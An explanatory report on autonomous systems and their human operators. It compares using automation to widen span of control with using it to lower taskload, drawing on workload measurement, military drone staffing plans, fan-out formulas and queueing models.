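# Autonomous systems and their operators: wider span of control or lower taskload

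## Two goals for an autonomous system, and the terms for comparing them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that works on a task for some time without step-by-step instructions. Examples include delivery robots, driverless cars, drones that fly a search pattern by themselves, and AI agents. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that uses tools such as a web browser. An autonomous system needs less of its operator's attention than a manually controlled machine would. An organisation can use the spare attention to have one person run more systems, or it can give that person less to do.

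Take an invented case. A mountain rescue service searches hillsides with a drone that needs an operator's full attention from take-off to landing. The service then buys a model that follows a search pattern without help and needs the operator for only 15% of the time, to approve a change of route or look at a doubtful picture. The service can leave the operator with one drone and 85% of the time free. It can also hand the operator four drones, which cover up to four times as much hillside and keep the operator busy for about 60% of the time. (The 60% is an average. Now and then two drones will need the operator at once, and one of them will have to wait.)

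Both arrangements use the same machine, but they differ in output and taskload. Taskload means the demands on the operator, such as decisions, alerts or minutes of attention per hour. The old drone needed 60 minutes of attention every hour, while one new drone needs 9 and four need 36. An operator with four new drones therefore spends less time on them than on the old one, but has to keep four searches apart instead of one. Whether that job is easier or harder depends on the measure used.

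### Automation and the two senses of autonomy

Automation means that a machine does something a person would otherwise do. Autonomy is how far the machine can be left to itself while doing it. Cruise control automates a car's speed-keeping, but the driver still has to watch the road constantly. The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to acting, and with how much authority.

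In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) distinguish two meanings of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-direction (their word is "self-directedness") is its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-direction. NASA let the rovers do less unaided than they could, because a mistake would have had such serious consequences, and a sizeable team of engineers managed their work in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues call this limited use of a machine's abilities under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is to let a machine act freely in a situation that exceeds its competence.

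The distinction matters for the rescue service because self-sufficiency alone does not free the operator. If a regulation obliges the operator to watch the new drone throughout the flight, it again takes 100% of the operator's attention, however well it flies. A machine with plenty of both qualities can still be hard to work with if it gives people no signs from which to predict what it will do next. Bradshaw and colleagues borrow the phrase "strong silent automation" for such machines.

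They also object to treating autonomy as a component that a manufacturer can install. A thermostat does its narrow job without help until it goes out of calibration or is used outdoors in extreme cold. On this view, autonomy describes the fit between a machine, its work and the situation, so the drone's 15% applies only to a certain hillside in certain weather. In fog it might be 40%, and one person could then no longer handle four drones.

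A single scale of "levels of autonomy" is of limited use for the same reason. A machine can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-direction, so it has no obvious place on the scale. The US Defense Science Board, whose report prompted the article, advised the Department of Defense to stop debating the levels. It argued, among other things, that a mission consists of many functions that change as it goes on, each with its own division of work between person and computer. The board added that people supervise all machines to some degree.

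### Supervisory control

This supervision is called supervisory control: a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while machines carry out the actions. It is closely related to remote control, but the operator's distance from the machine does not distinguish the two. A pilot who steers a drone by video from another continent is controlling it manually, while an attendant inside a lift who presses "door open" for a latecomer is supervising, because the doors otherwise close by themselves.

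The lift example comes from Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council. The report gives a strict and a broad definition of supervisory control. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop by sensing the effect of its own actions and correcting them, with only general authorisation from the person. In the broad sense, the computer need only turn a short command into detailed actions, or raw data into a summary, even without immediate feedback. The supervisor may be unable to tell which is happening, because everything they see has passed through the computer.

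Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps. The rescue operator plans the search, instructs the drone, monitors the flight with small adjustments, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the result for the next plan. The work is intermittent and involves more thinking than steering. One person may also supervise many lower-level control systems, which the report calls "fanning out".

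How long the cycle takes depends partly on trust. An operator who distrusts the system may spend much more time checking its low-level functions, and Sheridan and Hennessy stress that this behaviour depends on the system's perceived rather than actual trustworthiness. One operator could therefore need 15% of their time for each drone while another needs 30%, even if the drones are identical.

### Three numbers under one name

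Span of control is the number of systems one person is responsible for at the same time. Management writers use the same term for the number of employees who report to one manager. Supervisory control is a kind of work and doesn't depend on the number of systems, so the operator of one self-flying drone does supervisory control with a span of one.

In practice, people use the phrase for three different quantities. Suppose a company owns 60 of the new drones and has five operators on duty. Twenty drones are charging and 40 are in the air.

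- **Systems in the fleet divided by staff on duty.** Sixty drones and five operators make 12 drones per person. If the company also counts the ten technicians who change batteries, the figure drops to four.
- **Systems assigned to a person.** Each operator answers for eight of the 40 drones in flight.
- **Systems a person can keep productive.** At 15% of an operator's time per drone, eight drones would need 120% of it. Six is the most that one operator could keep at work, and the real number is lower, because requests collide. Researchers estimate this limit, under the name fan-out, from how long a system can work alone and how long each intervention takes.

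For this company, a figure of 12 in a press release and an engineer's figure of six or fewer could both be true. The gap between eight and six matters most to the operator, who remains responsible for the drones circling while they wait for an answer. Bradshaw and colleagues remark that only people bear responsibility for consequences.

### Taskload, workload and effectiveness

Workload is the share of the operator's mental capacity that the task's demands take up. In a study of air traffic control, *Investigating the Validity of Performance and Objective Workload Evaluation Research (POWER)*, Manning, Mills and colleagues (2001) use "taskload" for the traffic events a controller faces and "workload" for the controller's reaction to them, including the effort the controller feels. Ten aircraft are the same taskload for a trainee and a veteran, but the trainee's workload will be higher. The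 layout and traffic pattern of the airspace also affect workload. Ten aircraft on parallel courses are easier to handle than ten that climb and descend across each other's paths.

Effectiveness is how much of the job the operator and the systems accomplish together, and how well. Greater output does not always make the work more effective. Four drones may photograph four times as much hillside as one, but the search is no more effective if the hurried operator overlooks the missing walker in one of the pictures.

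Gawron's *Human Workload* gives an example from an army study in which taskload, workload and performance change separately. A helicopter pilot who has to hold a constant hover rates the workload at 70 on a scale of 0 to 100. When the pilot also has to target a tank, the rating may again be 70. Taskload has risen, but the pilot has kept workload level by hovering less precisely, so the helicopter now drifts by a few feet. Someone who looked only at the ratings would conclude that the additional task had no effect. The same can happen when an employer adds a fourth drone and the operator copes by looking at each picture for half as long.

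Authors use these terms differently, so readers have to check what each author means. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Mental Versus Physical Workload* reports that there is no agreed definition of workload. One of the two main approaches it describes treats workload as a requirement of the task, which this report calls taskload.

### Situation awareness

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. These three parts correspond to the engineer Mica Endsley's model, which *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) describes as arguably the most used by researchers. People can perceive what is happening but misread what it means. Adams and Pew (1990), in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, recount the crash of an airliner whose crew took off from Detroit without lowering the flaps. The crew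 had been warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. When the aircraft failed to climb properly, they noticed the symptoms and reacted to them as windshear.

Low workload does not indicate good awareness. Adams and Pew quote a pilot who said of the cockpits that preceded computer displays, "the workload was high but you were always aware of what's going on". The newer cockpits automated much of the hands-on work, and critics complained that they distanced pilots from the aircraft. Adams and Pew argue that building awareness takes mental effort, which competes with the pilot's other tasks, and so counts as part of the workload.

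The two rescue operators therefore face different difficulties. The operator with four drones has to work out the state of each search again on returning to it. The operator with one drone has ample time to follow the search but little that compels attention, and may experience underload, in which too little demand lowers attention and performance. Experiments have found that removing tasks can harm attention.

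### How researchers measure workload, and what they miss

Taskload is the easier quantity to record, because one can count events. The simplest measure is utilisation, the fraction of time the operator spends on requests or interventions (15% with one drone and 60% with four). Counts miss work that leaves no trace. Manning and colleagues point out that air traffic controllers continually project mentally where aircraft will be, but take visible action much less often. In their study, 16 instructors watched replays of eight traffic samples and estimated how hard the original controllers had worked. Some counts that software extracted from the same recordings were related to these estimates, but their relation to performance was less clear. The comparison is weak evidence, because the instructors were judging someone else's effort.

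Most researchers therefore ask the operator. The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which despite its name measures workload rather than taskload. According to NASA's manual, the respondent marks six scales, each a line divided into 20 equal intervals and scored from 0 to 100. The respondent then picks, from each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. A scale's weight is the number of times it was picked. The table shows this procedure with invented answers from the operator with four drones.

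| Scale | What the respondent rates | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, turning, controlling | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure from the pace of the task | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Performance | Success in reaching the goals (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 40 | 1 | 40 |
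| Effort | How hard the person had to work for that result | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | Irritation and stress as against contentment | 50 | 2 | 100 |

The products add up to 1,000, and dividing by 15, the sum of the weights, gives a workload of about 67. Many researchers now use the unweighted average of the six ratings, which here is about 52. NASA introduced the weights to reduce differences between respondents. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, a review for human-computer interaction, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) cite later work that attributes this improvement to averaging itself, and they describe the unweighted version as the recommended one. The two scores are not interchangeable, so comparisons between studies have to account for which one each study used.

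Babaei and colleagues find several problems with the index, which NASA describes as the gold standard for subjective workload. In two samples, people who had nothing to do but wait scored 12.0 and 14.8 rather than zero. Ratings also follow an S-shaped curve, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60. Performance can affect the ratings too, since people who have done badly tend to report a higher workload. In the reviewers' own experiment, neither the index nor a rival questionnaire proved convincingly sensitive, and there was little evidence that the two measured the same thing. That was one experiment on a computer task, so it does not settle how well the index works for drone crews, but it is still a good reason not to rely much on a difference of a few points.

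Secondary tasks measure spare capacity without a questionnaire. The researcher gives the operator a small extra job, such as answering spoken sums, and takes any decline in the answers as a sign that the main job has used up the spare capacity. The extra job may disturb the main one, and it measures only the capacity that the two share. Multiple resource theory, as Babaei and colleagues summarise it, holds that seeing and hearing draw on partly separate resources, so a driver copes better with spoken directions than with written ones. An operator whose eyes are fully occupied by four video feeds might still do the sums without trouble.

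Researchers can record physiological signals, such as heart rate, pupil size or brain activity, continuously and without asking the operator questions. But these signals also respond to things other than mental work, such as physical exertion for heart rate and light for pupil size. When a task gets harder, they do not reliably agree with ratings or with one another. Babaei and colleagues take this disagreement as a sign that "workload" may refer to several different things.

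Timing is a difficulty for all of these methods. An operator who is busy 60% of the time may work at a steady pace, or may sit idle for ten minutes and then face three drones at once, and the average can be the same in both cases. Researchers can ask for a rating every few minutes. One technique for air traffic controllers uses a tone and a light to prompt them to press one of seven buttons, but Manning and colleagues warn that the prompts may add to the workload or interfere with the job. They also warn that a rating after the session may give too much weight to how it began or ended. NASA's manual presents delayed ratings as less of a problem. In two simulations, people who rated their work while watching a replay gave scores close to those they had given at the time.

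## Why organisations want autonomous systems: stated aims and staffing costs

Buyers and designers of autonomous systems usually say they want more output from existing staff, a smaller wage bill, fewer people in danger and an easier job for the operator. The first two aims call for a wider span of control, and the last calls for a lower taskload. Some of the most explicit plans are those of armed forces for drones.

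### Inverting the ratio

In the 2000s, most working robots each needed several people to run them. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, give three reasons for wanting one person to run several robots instead: lower costs, extended human capabilities and a more effective system. They do not list making the operator's job easier, and they describe the single operator as having a high workload.

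In *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006) say that a NATO task group from seven countries similarly aimed to use uninhabited vehicles as "force multipliers", meaning equipment that lets the same number of troops achieve more. They give the example of changing from three operators for one vehicle to one operator for three vehicles, a ninefold rise in vehicles per person. They expected such a ratio to require intelligent help from the machine. They also hoped to multiply the force by drawing operators from a broader pool of people, which would help even if the ratio stayed the same.

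Keeping people out of danger is a separate aim. Draper and colleagues repeat the common description of tasks suited to these vehicles as "dull, dirty and dangerous". A bomb-disposal robot protects its operators just as well if three people run it, so safety justifies buying the robot but not widening anyone's span of control. Dullness is harder to remove, because someone watching a machine do a dull job may still be bored.

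By 2009 the US Air Force had a practical reason to want a wider span of control. It used its larger drones for "combat air patrols", in which aircraft take turns to stay over an area, and the number of patrols had grown from five in 2004 to 38. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan*, General Schwartz, then chief of staff, said the programme should move toward multi-aircraft control, in which one pilot flies several drones. Deptula (2009) estimated what this would save across 50 patrols in *Air Force Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Plan 2009-2047*.

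| Arrangement for 50 patrols | Pilots needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 500, plus 70 for seven aircraft in transit: 570 | – |
| Multi-aircraft control | 250 | 56% |
| Multi-aircraft control for 25 patrols, automation for the other 25 | 125, plus 25 to monitor the automated patrols: 150 | 74% |

(The briefing prints 64% for the last saving, but its own pilot numbers give 74%.)

Under this plan, one pilot could fly up to four aircraft, but the number of pilots per patrol only halves, from ten to five. Each control station handles two patrols and one aircraft in transit, and Deptula sets aside some of the remaining capacity for surges in demand. An employer who assigned four aircraft to every pilot would have no spare capacity for those surges.

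Deptula also compares drones with harbour cranes. A conventional harbour has four operators per crane and an automated one has one operator per six cranes, which he presents as a 24-fold increase in efficiency. That figure measures cranes per operator and doesn't account for how fast the cranes unload ships.

The Air Force's savings were projections. Four years later, Cook and Smallman (2013) wrote in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* that earlier attempts to give each operator more vehicles, including multi-aircraft control of the Predator drone, had had limited success. The Department of Defense still planned for one supervisor, helped by automation, to do work that then took two or three people. Cook and Smallman, who interviewed 27 experts, wrote that automation can reduce workload but can also weaken situation awareness and make it less clear who is accountable.

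They were also concerned that control stations already supported operators poorly, even with a single vehicle. The Air Force's three largest types of drone had 9.31 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 3.03 for its whole fleet. Those accidents suggest that operators had little attention to spare, but they happened under the old staffing, so they are not evidence about wider spans of control.

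Navies have pursued a related aim by designing warships for smaller crews, though nobody on board has to supervise a second ship.

### One report with both goals

The Defense Science Board, a committee that independently advises the US Secretary of Defense, combines the two goals most openly in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Murphy and Shields, who chaired the task force behind the report, write in *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (2012) that its terms of reference included the effects of autonomy on training and force structure, with a focus on cheaper weapon systems and fewer people deployed forward.

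The board replied that the true value of unmanned systems is to extend and complement what people can do, "not to provide a direct human replacement". A drone can stay over an area for longer than 12 hours, which the board gave as the nominal limit for a pilot in a cockpit. Robots let soldiers deal with roadside bombs from a distance. The board added that, with proper design, these systems can also reduce the high cognitive load on their operators.

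Elsewhere in the report, the board argues for fewer staff. It expects well-designed systems to let one person operate several vehicles in many types of mission, and with budget cuts ahead, it thinks the manpower savings "may be an important benefit". It would have the computer handle take-off, landing and navigation, and a person make critical decisions, such as whether to release weapons. In one passage, the board expects added autonomy to improve performance while reducing both manpower and workload.

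All of this is possible only up to a point. The mountain rescue operator with four new drones still has less to do than with one old drone. With six, the operator would be busy 90% of the time, and almost all of the gain would have gone into reducing staffing.

In the field, drones had increased the need for staff. The Air Force had declared that its most critical staffing problem was manning its unmanned aircraft, and the Defense Science Board writes that 170 people commonly supported a single patrol. The Air Force had expected to fly 20 patrols, but commanders came to want 85 around the clock. Troops also used the drones in ways the designers had not foreseen. When the automation could not cope, the services added people to work around its limits.

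If ten of the 170 people are pilots, halving the number of pilots removes only five posts, or 3% of the total. About a third of the staff behind Air Force drones work on the sensor data, and the board reports that they were struggling to keep up. A pilot who flies twice as many drones may send these analysts twice as much video. The employer must then hire more analysts, automate their work, or leave some of the video unwatched.

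Such plans make a mistake the board calls the "Substitution Myth", which is to replace a person with a machine without considering how the machine changes work patterns, responsibilities and training. One warning sign is a system that needs more people or more training than its developers promised.

A later study by the board, Llorens's *Defense Science Board Summer Study on Autonomy*, also emphasised capability. It lists autonomy's main benefits as fewer people in harm's way, better and faster decisions when time is short, and missions that would otherwise be impossible.

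### What a wider span saves

The wage bill shows how much an employer gains from each increase in span. If an operator who costs $30 an hour supervises N systems, supervision costs 30/N dollars for each hour that one system runs (a system-hour). The $30 is illustrative and excludes the machines, training and all other staff. The table adds an invented cost for failures that the operator misses.

| Systems per operator | Supervision per system-hour | Saving over the row above | Missed failures per system-hour (invented) | Total |
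|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | – | $0.30 | $30.30 |
| 3 | $10.00 | $20.00 | $0.90 | $10.90 |
| 10 | $3.00 | $7.00 | $3.00 | $6.00 |
| 43 | $0.70 | $2.30 | $12.90 | $13.60 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few systems added to an operator's span. A span of three removes two-thirds of the original supervision cost, and a span of ten removes 90%. Adding a second system saves $15 per system-hour, adding an eleventh saves 27 cents, and adding a forty-fourth saves less than two cents. Spans as wide as 43 come up in robotaxi fleets, where even a small saving per vehicle adds up over thousands of hours.

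The cost of missed failures may instead rise with the span. An operator with many systems is likely to take longer to notice that one has failed, and may not notice at all. If each system in the operator's care adds 30 cents per system-hour to the expected cost of such misses, as assumed in the table, the cheapest span is ten (the square root of 30/0.30), and a span of 43 costs more than twice as much. If each system adds only three cents, the cheapest span is about 32, and a span of 43 costs less than a span of ten.

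An employer choosing a span therefore needs to know how often operators miss failures at each span and what a miss costs, as well as what it pays in wages. If a miss costs $5,000, one additional miss in about 2,200 system-hours cancels the $2.30 per system-hour saved by going from ten systems to 43. An operator with 43 systems reaches that total in 51 hours of work.

The straight line in this example is also a simplification, because operators may cope well up to a certain number of systems and then suddenly lose track.

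### From counting drones to sharing missions

Experienced drone operators reached such a limit in four studies by Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), reported in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*. The studies took place in simulated control rooms, with three to ten experts in each condition, and the researchers improved the displays as they went. They first asked how many drones one operator can control, which is the question managers ask. They explain that managers want fewer operators to reduce training and manpower costs. By the end, the researchers were asking how a team should divide its missions.

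Porat and colleagues started with the narrow task of checking that each drone was working. Five operators each compared the readings from five drones with a paper checklist. They needed five minutes per drone, found the work exhausting and could not imagine adding a sixth drone. The researchers then put all the drones on one screen and marked each reading as normal, a warning or a fault. The check then took two minutes, and operators spotted most faults within about five seconds. With further changes, the operators could supervise 15 drones efficiently, but in one version they felt they were losing control when the seventeenth appeared.

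When Porat and colleagues added graphs of each reading over time, operators usually traced a fault to its source in less than five minutes, compared with an average of 13 before. But they could handle only ten drones, fewer than before, mainly because they spent more time on diagnosis. A manager who looked only at the ratio of drones to operators would have considered the graphs a step backwards. The same five people took part in every round, so practice may explain some of the gains.

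Controlling the drones' missions was much harder than checking their condition. Ten experts followed a moving vehicle through a city, with either one drone or a linked pair in which the second positioned itself relative to the first. They kept the target locked 42% of the time with the pair and 31% with one drone. They then had to guard a building, track a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline with three drones. Seven of the ten gave up before the scenarios ended.

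Porat and colleagues next compared single operators with teams that had the same number of drones. Everyone had to report vehicles entering and leaving a building and track suspicious ones. Some of the single operators had extra tools that could, for example, make a camera repeat a chosen path or link two drones.

| Arrangement | Missed exits | Missed entrances | Repeat reports of the same vehicle | Time to stabilise the mission |
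|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two operators, two drones | 2% | 3% | 15% | 10 min |
| One operator, two drones | 2% | 4% | 5% | 6 min |
| One operator with tools, two drones | 3% | 3% | 5% | 2 min |
| Three operators, three drones | 1% | 1% | 25% | 13 min |
| One operator with tools, three drones | 3% | 3% | 8% | 3.5 min |

With two drones, adding a second operator lowered the taskload but barely improved detection. The teams called the mission calm, even boring, while people working alone found it challenging but not overloading. With three drones, the teams missed fewer vehicles than the single operators, even though only the single operators had the tools. However, team members often reported the same vehicle twice. With four drones, the single operators felt lost and some ignored one of the video feeds, while the four-person teams talked constantly. The groups were small, so the percentages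 suggest a pattern rather than precise rates.

The last study used a slow ground robot that patrolled a border fence. When one person steered and another watched the fence for hazards, they missed 2% of them. One person who did both jobs missed 5% and took nine seconds to identify a hazard, compared with three seconds for the pair. One person who only watched the cameras of five robots missed 3%. So a single operator could watch five robots more easily than both steer one and watch its camera. But that observer steered none of the robots, so an employer would still need people or software to drive them.

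Porat and colleagues conclude that one operator is preferable when the tasks are similar or the areas overlap, and a team is preferable when the video feeds are unrelated. They aim for two drones per operator, with a third on demand, and up to six to supervise if the areas are related. They also cite a parallel study of missions over a city, in which the first two drones contributed most and any beyond the fourth added very little. Widening an operator's span of control on such a mission soon stops improving the result, and it also soon stops saving much in wages.

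### The same choice with AI agents

A firm that buys AI agents may want more output, fewer staff or relief from tedious work. Suppose an insurer has ten clerks who settle 400 claims a day, and an agent halves the time a clerk spends on each claim. The insurer can now settle 800 claims with ten clerks or 400 claims with five. These options differ financially, but both double the number of claims each clerk settles, from 40 a day to 80. The clerks have time left over, for harder cases or an easier day, only if the insurer keeps all ten of them on 400 claims.

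Managers could truthfully say in all three cases that the agent takes over tedious work. The clerks might disagree, since checking 80 claims that an agent has prepared can be more tedious than settling 40 themselves. A firm's announcement is evidence of what its managers hope for, but someone has to measure the work before and after the agent arrives to find out whether it halves the time and whether the clerks feel any relief.

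## Models of how many systems one person can supervise

In the early 2000s, robotics researchers began to estimate fan-out, the number of systems one person can keep productive, from two quantities. Interaction time (IT) is how long an operator spends on one system each time it needs attention. Neglect time (NT) is how long the system can then work acceptably without attention. Suppose the mountain rescue operator spends 27 seconds on a drone, which then searches alone for 153 seconds. The drone takes up 27 of every 180 seconds, or 15% of the operator's time, the same share as before.

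### Fan-out and the operator's free time

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the fraction of a person's time that one robot takes up its attention demand. Fan-out is the inverse:

attention demand = IT / (IT + NT)

fan-out = 1 / attention demand = (IT + NT) / IT

For the drone, fan-out is 180/27, or 6.7. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) reach the same result in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* by counting how many interactions fit into one neglect time. While one drone searches alone for 153 seconds, the operator has time for 5.7 interactions with other drones. Counting the first drone brings the total to 6.7, so the limit is still six whole drones.

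The result depends on the minimum performance considered acceptable. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot's performance as declining from the moment the operator looks away, with neglect time ending when it falls to that minimum. If the rescue service sets a higher minimum, the operator has to come back sooner. With a neglect time of 108 seconds, the same drone has a fan-out of five.

Olsen and Goodrich define free time as one minus the attention demand, which leaves 85% of the operator's time free with one drone. With N drones, free time is 1 − N × attention demand, which reaches zero when N equals the fan-out.

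Better drones don't change this. Suppose the next model can search alone for 306 seconds, twice as long. Its attention demand would be 8.1% and its fan-out 12.3. An operator who keeps four drones would be busy 32% of the time, down from 60%. A service that staffs by fan-out would assign twelve drones and keep the operator busy 97% of the time. All the time saved by the better drone would go into a wider span of control. Crandall and colleagues ask "what better way to use this free time" than on more robots or other tasks. They also write that interactions should not overburden the operator, but the formula has no term for burden.

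A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen it by slowing the robot down, because a slow robot takes longer to get into trouble. A robot that accepts instructions in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take more time than the robot saves. They also count the engineer's work, so a robot that its designer has to keep reprogramming may run unattended for only a fraction of the time people spend on it.

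### Tests with simulated robots

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, first tried to measure neglect time without an operator. They put a simulated robot at a random place in a maze, gave it a random goal and timed it until it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than people left the robots alone in practice, so the fan-out predictions were too high.

Videotapes of people using the robots suggested three reasons. Users saw a dead end coming and redirected the robot before it got stuck. They often did not trust a robot to work its way around small obstacles, so they gave it short, safe tasks. The researchers also had no good measure of how much of a robot's activity happened while the user was attending to it.

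Olsen and Wood therefore replaced neglect time with activity time (AT), which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Fan-out is then AT/IT. Activity time equals neglect time plus any part of the interaction time during which the robot is working. A car moves while its driver steers and can hardly be neglected, so its fan-out is about one. A factory robot does nothing during a day of set-up and then runs for months, so its activity time is all neglect time. If the rescue drone keeps searching while the operator interacts with it, its fan-out is still 6.7. If it hovers and waits, its fan-out is 153/27, or 5.7.

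Olsen and Wood tested the formula by giving people 18 simulated robots and a maze with ten hidden targets. They used three types of robot. The simple type stopped at any obstacle, the bouncing type slid past small obstacles but got caught in dead ends, and the planning type found its way around anything within its sensor range. Eight people each ran eight races against one another for prize money. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots in motion.

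Interaction effort was calculated by dividing activity time by fan-out, because interactions are mostly thinking and could not be timed directly. All three robots had the same controls, so if the formula was right, the effort should have been the same for each.

| Robot | Obstacles in the maze | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
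| Bouncing | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Planning | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

Fan-out varied sixfold, while the effort stayed near three and did not differ significantly between robots. This pattern supports the formula, although with so few people a small difference in effort could have gone undetected. The surroundings also affected fan-out. In the table, the planning robot's fan-out fell from 9.09 to 5.11 when the maze had more obstacles.

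A smaller screen, on which users had to scroll to see the whole maze, raised the effort by 25% to 46% and lowered the planning robot's fan-out to 3.97. The effort was also no longer equal across robots. Users of the simple robot could keep barely one moving, spent their time entering commands, and did little planning.

Olsen and Wood also varied the robots' speed. When the bouncing robot went five times as fast, its fan-out dropped from 4.44 to 1.62. But the robots together covered about 80% more ground, calculated as fan-out multiplied by speed. A manager who chose the setting with the higher fan-out would therefore get the slower search.

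Fan-out is a maximum, and few operators could work a whole shift at the pace they reach when competing for prize money. In earlier trials, Olsen and Wood paid people simply for taking part, and many kept fewer robots moving than they easily could have. The researchers treated this as a lack of motivation, and noted that supervising several robots is more mentally demanding than supervising one. These participants in effect chose a lower taskload over a wider span.

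### Why interaction time grows with the span

Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction time into four parts: choosing which robot to attend to, working out its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan as a command. The first two take longer with more robots, because an operator with only one doesn't have to choose and usually remembers where it is. The formula, however, treats interaction time as a fixed property of the system.

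Software can choose which robot the operator sees next, but Olsen and Goodrich describe a drawback in each method. Showing the robots in strict rotation may leave the one in most trouble until last. Showing the one that seems to need the most help works only if the software judges this correctly. It might keep selecting a robot with a broken wheel because the robot makes no progress, when the operator should abandon it. Automatic selection can also leave the operator wondering why a robot has appeared. Olsen and Goodrich think that regaining context is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are.

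If each additional drone adds two seconds to every interaction, the limit drops from six drones to five. An operator with five drones spends 35 seconds on each interaction and is busy 93% of the time. With a sixth drone, the interactions would take 117% of the operator's time.

### When requests arrive at random

Fan-out also assumes that the drones ask for help one after another, each as the operator finishes with the last. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, offers a way to estimate the cost when requests collide. The rescue service has what is known as a finite-source queue, because a fixed number of drones make the requests and a drone that is already waiting can't make another. For N drones:

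R(N) = IT × (1 + Q(N−1))

X(N) = N / (NT + R(N))

Q(N) = X(N) × R(N), with Q(0) = 0

R is the average time from a drone's request until the operator has finished with it. X is the number of requests the operator completes per second, and Q is the average number of drones waiting or receiving attention. A single drone never waits, so R is 27 seconds, X is 1/180 and Q is 0.15. With two drones, an average of 0.15 drones are ahead of each new request, so R rises to 27 × 1.15, or 31 seconds. Repeating the steps gives the values for any number of drones. The calculation is exact if interaction times follow an exponential distribution, in which many are short and a few are long.

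| Drones assigned | Operator busy | Average wait for the operator | Drones searching unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0 s | 0.85 |
| 2 | 29% | 4 s | 1.7 |
| 4 | 55% | 15 s | 3.1 |
| 6 | 76% | 33 s | 4.3 |
| 8 | 90% | 61 s | 5.1 |
| 10 | 97% | 99 s | 5.5 |

With four drones, the operator is busy 55% of the time, not the 60% that simple multiplication gives. The figure is lower because a waiting drone stops searching and makes no new requests, so the difference isn't a benefit.

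Olsen and Wood expected effectiveness to level off in this way as a user receives more robots, which they called the fan-out plateau. They drew the expected curve but did not measure it, because testing each number of robots would have needed many runs. In the drone example, the plateau comes from the limit on the operator's time. An operator who never stops working can complete one interaction every 27 seconds, and each interaction gives a drone 153 seconds of searching. That keeps an average of 5.7 drones searching, however many the service owns. Going from four drones to six adds almost 1.2 working drones. Going from six to ten adds the same amount again and triples the average wait.

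The operator may reach a limit well before the plateau. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance became significantly worse once people were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the rescue operator should have five drones, which take up 66% of the operator's time. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo) describes a simulation that also suggests operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

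Effectiveness can level off for reasons unrelated to the operator. Olsen and Wood describe task saturation, where adding robots no longer helps with the task. For example, three robots reach a single target no sooner than one. Robots can also get in one another's way. This happened in Olsen and Wood's first trials, where all the robots started from the same corner, so the researchers had to spread them around the edge of the maze.

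The averages in the table also depend on the drones requesting help independently of one another, but a sudden gust may affect all of them at once. If six drones request help at the same time, the last one waits 135 seconds before the operator turns to it, four times the average in the table. With ten drones, it waits just over four minutes. Similarly, a power cut that disables a city's traffic lights could leave a whole fleet of driverless cars needing help at once. A span of control that works on an average day can therefore be far too wide when many systems need help together.

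### Requests that the operator does not notice

In the queue, the operator always knows that a drone is waiting. Cummings and Mitchell dropped that assumption. They distinguish three kinds of waiting: while the operator works out what to do, while the operator is busy with another vehicle, and while the operator has not realised that anything is wrong. The time spent working out what to do is already part of interaction time, so they add the other two (WT) to the formula:

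fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If the rescue drone waits an average of 27 seconds, as long as the interaction itself, its fan-out falls from 6.7 to 3.8.

Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, nine with flying experience, supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences in order to measure the waits. Each person used one of four displays, which ranged from a table of times to software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

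Lost awareness caused most of the waiting. Waits from lost awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for interactions and 35 seconds for queues, and they made up a larger share of the waiting in the busier session (72%) than in the quieter one (63%). When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits, the estimated capacity for the busier session fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the display, with the smallest drop for the most automated one. Even with that display, operators who had little to do failed to notice some of the drones that needed attention.

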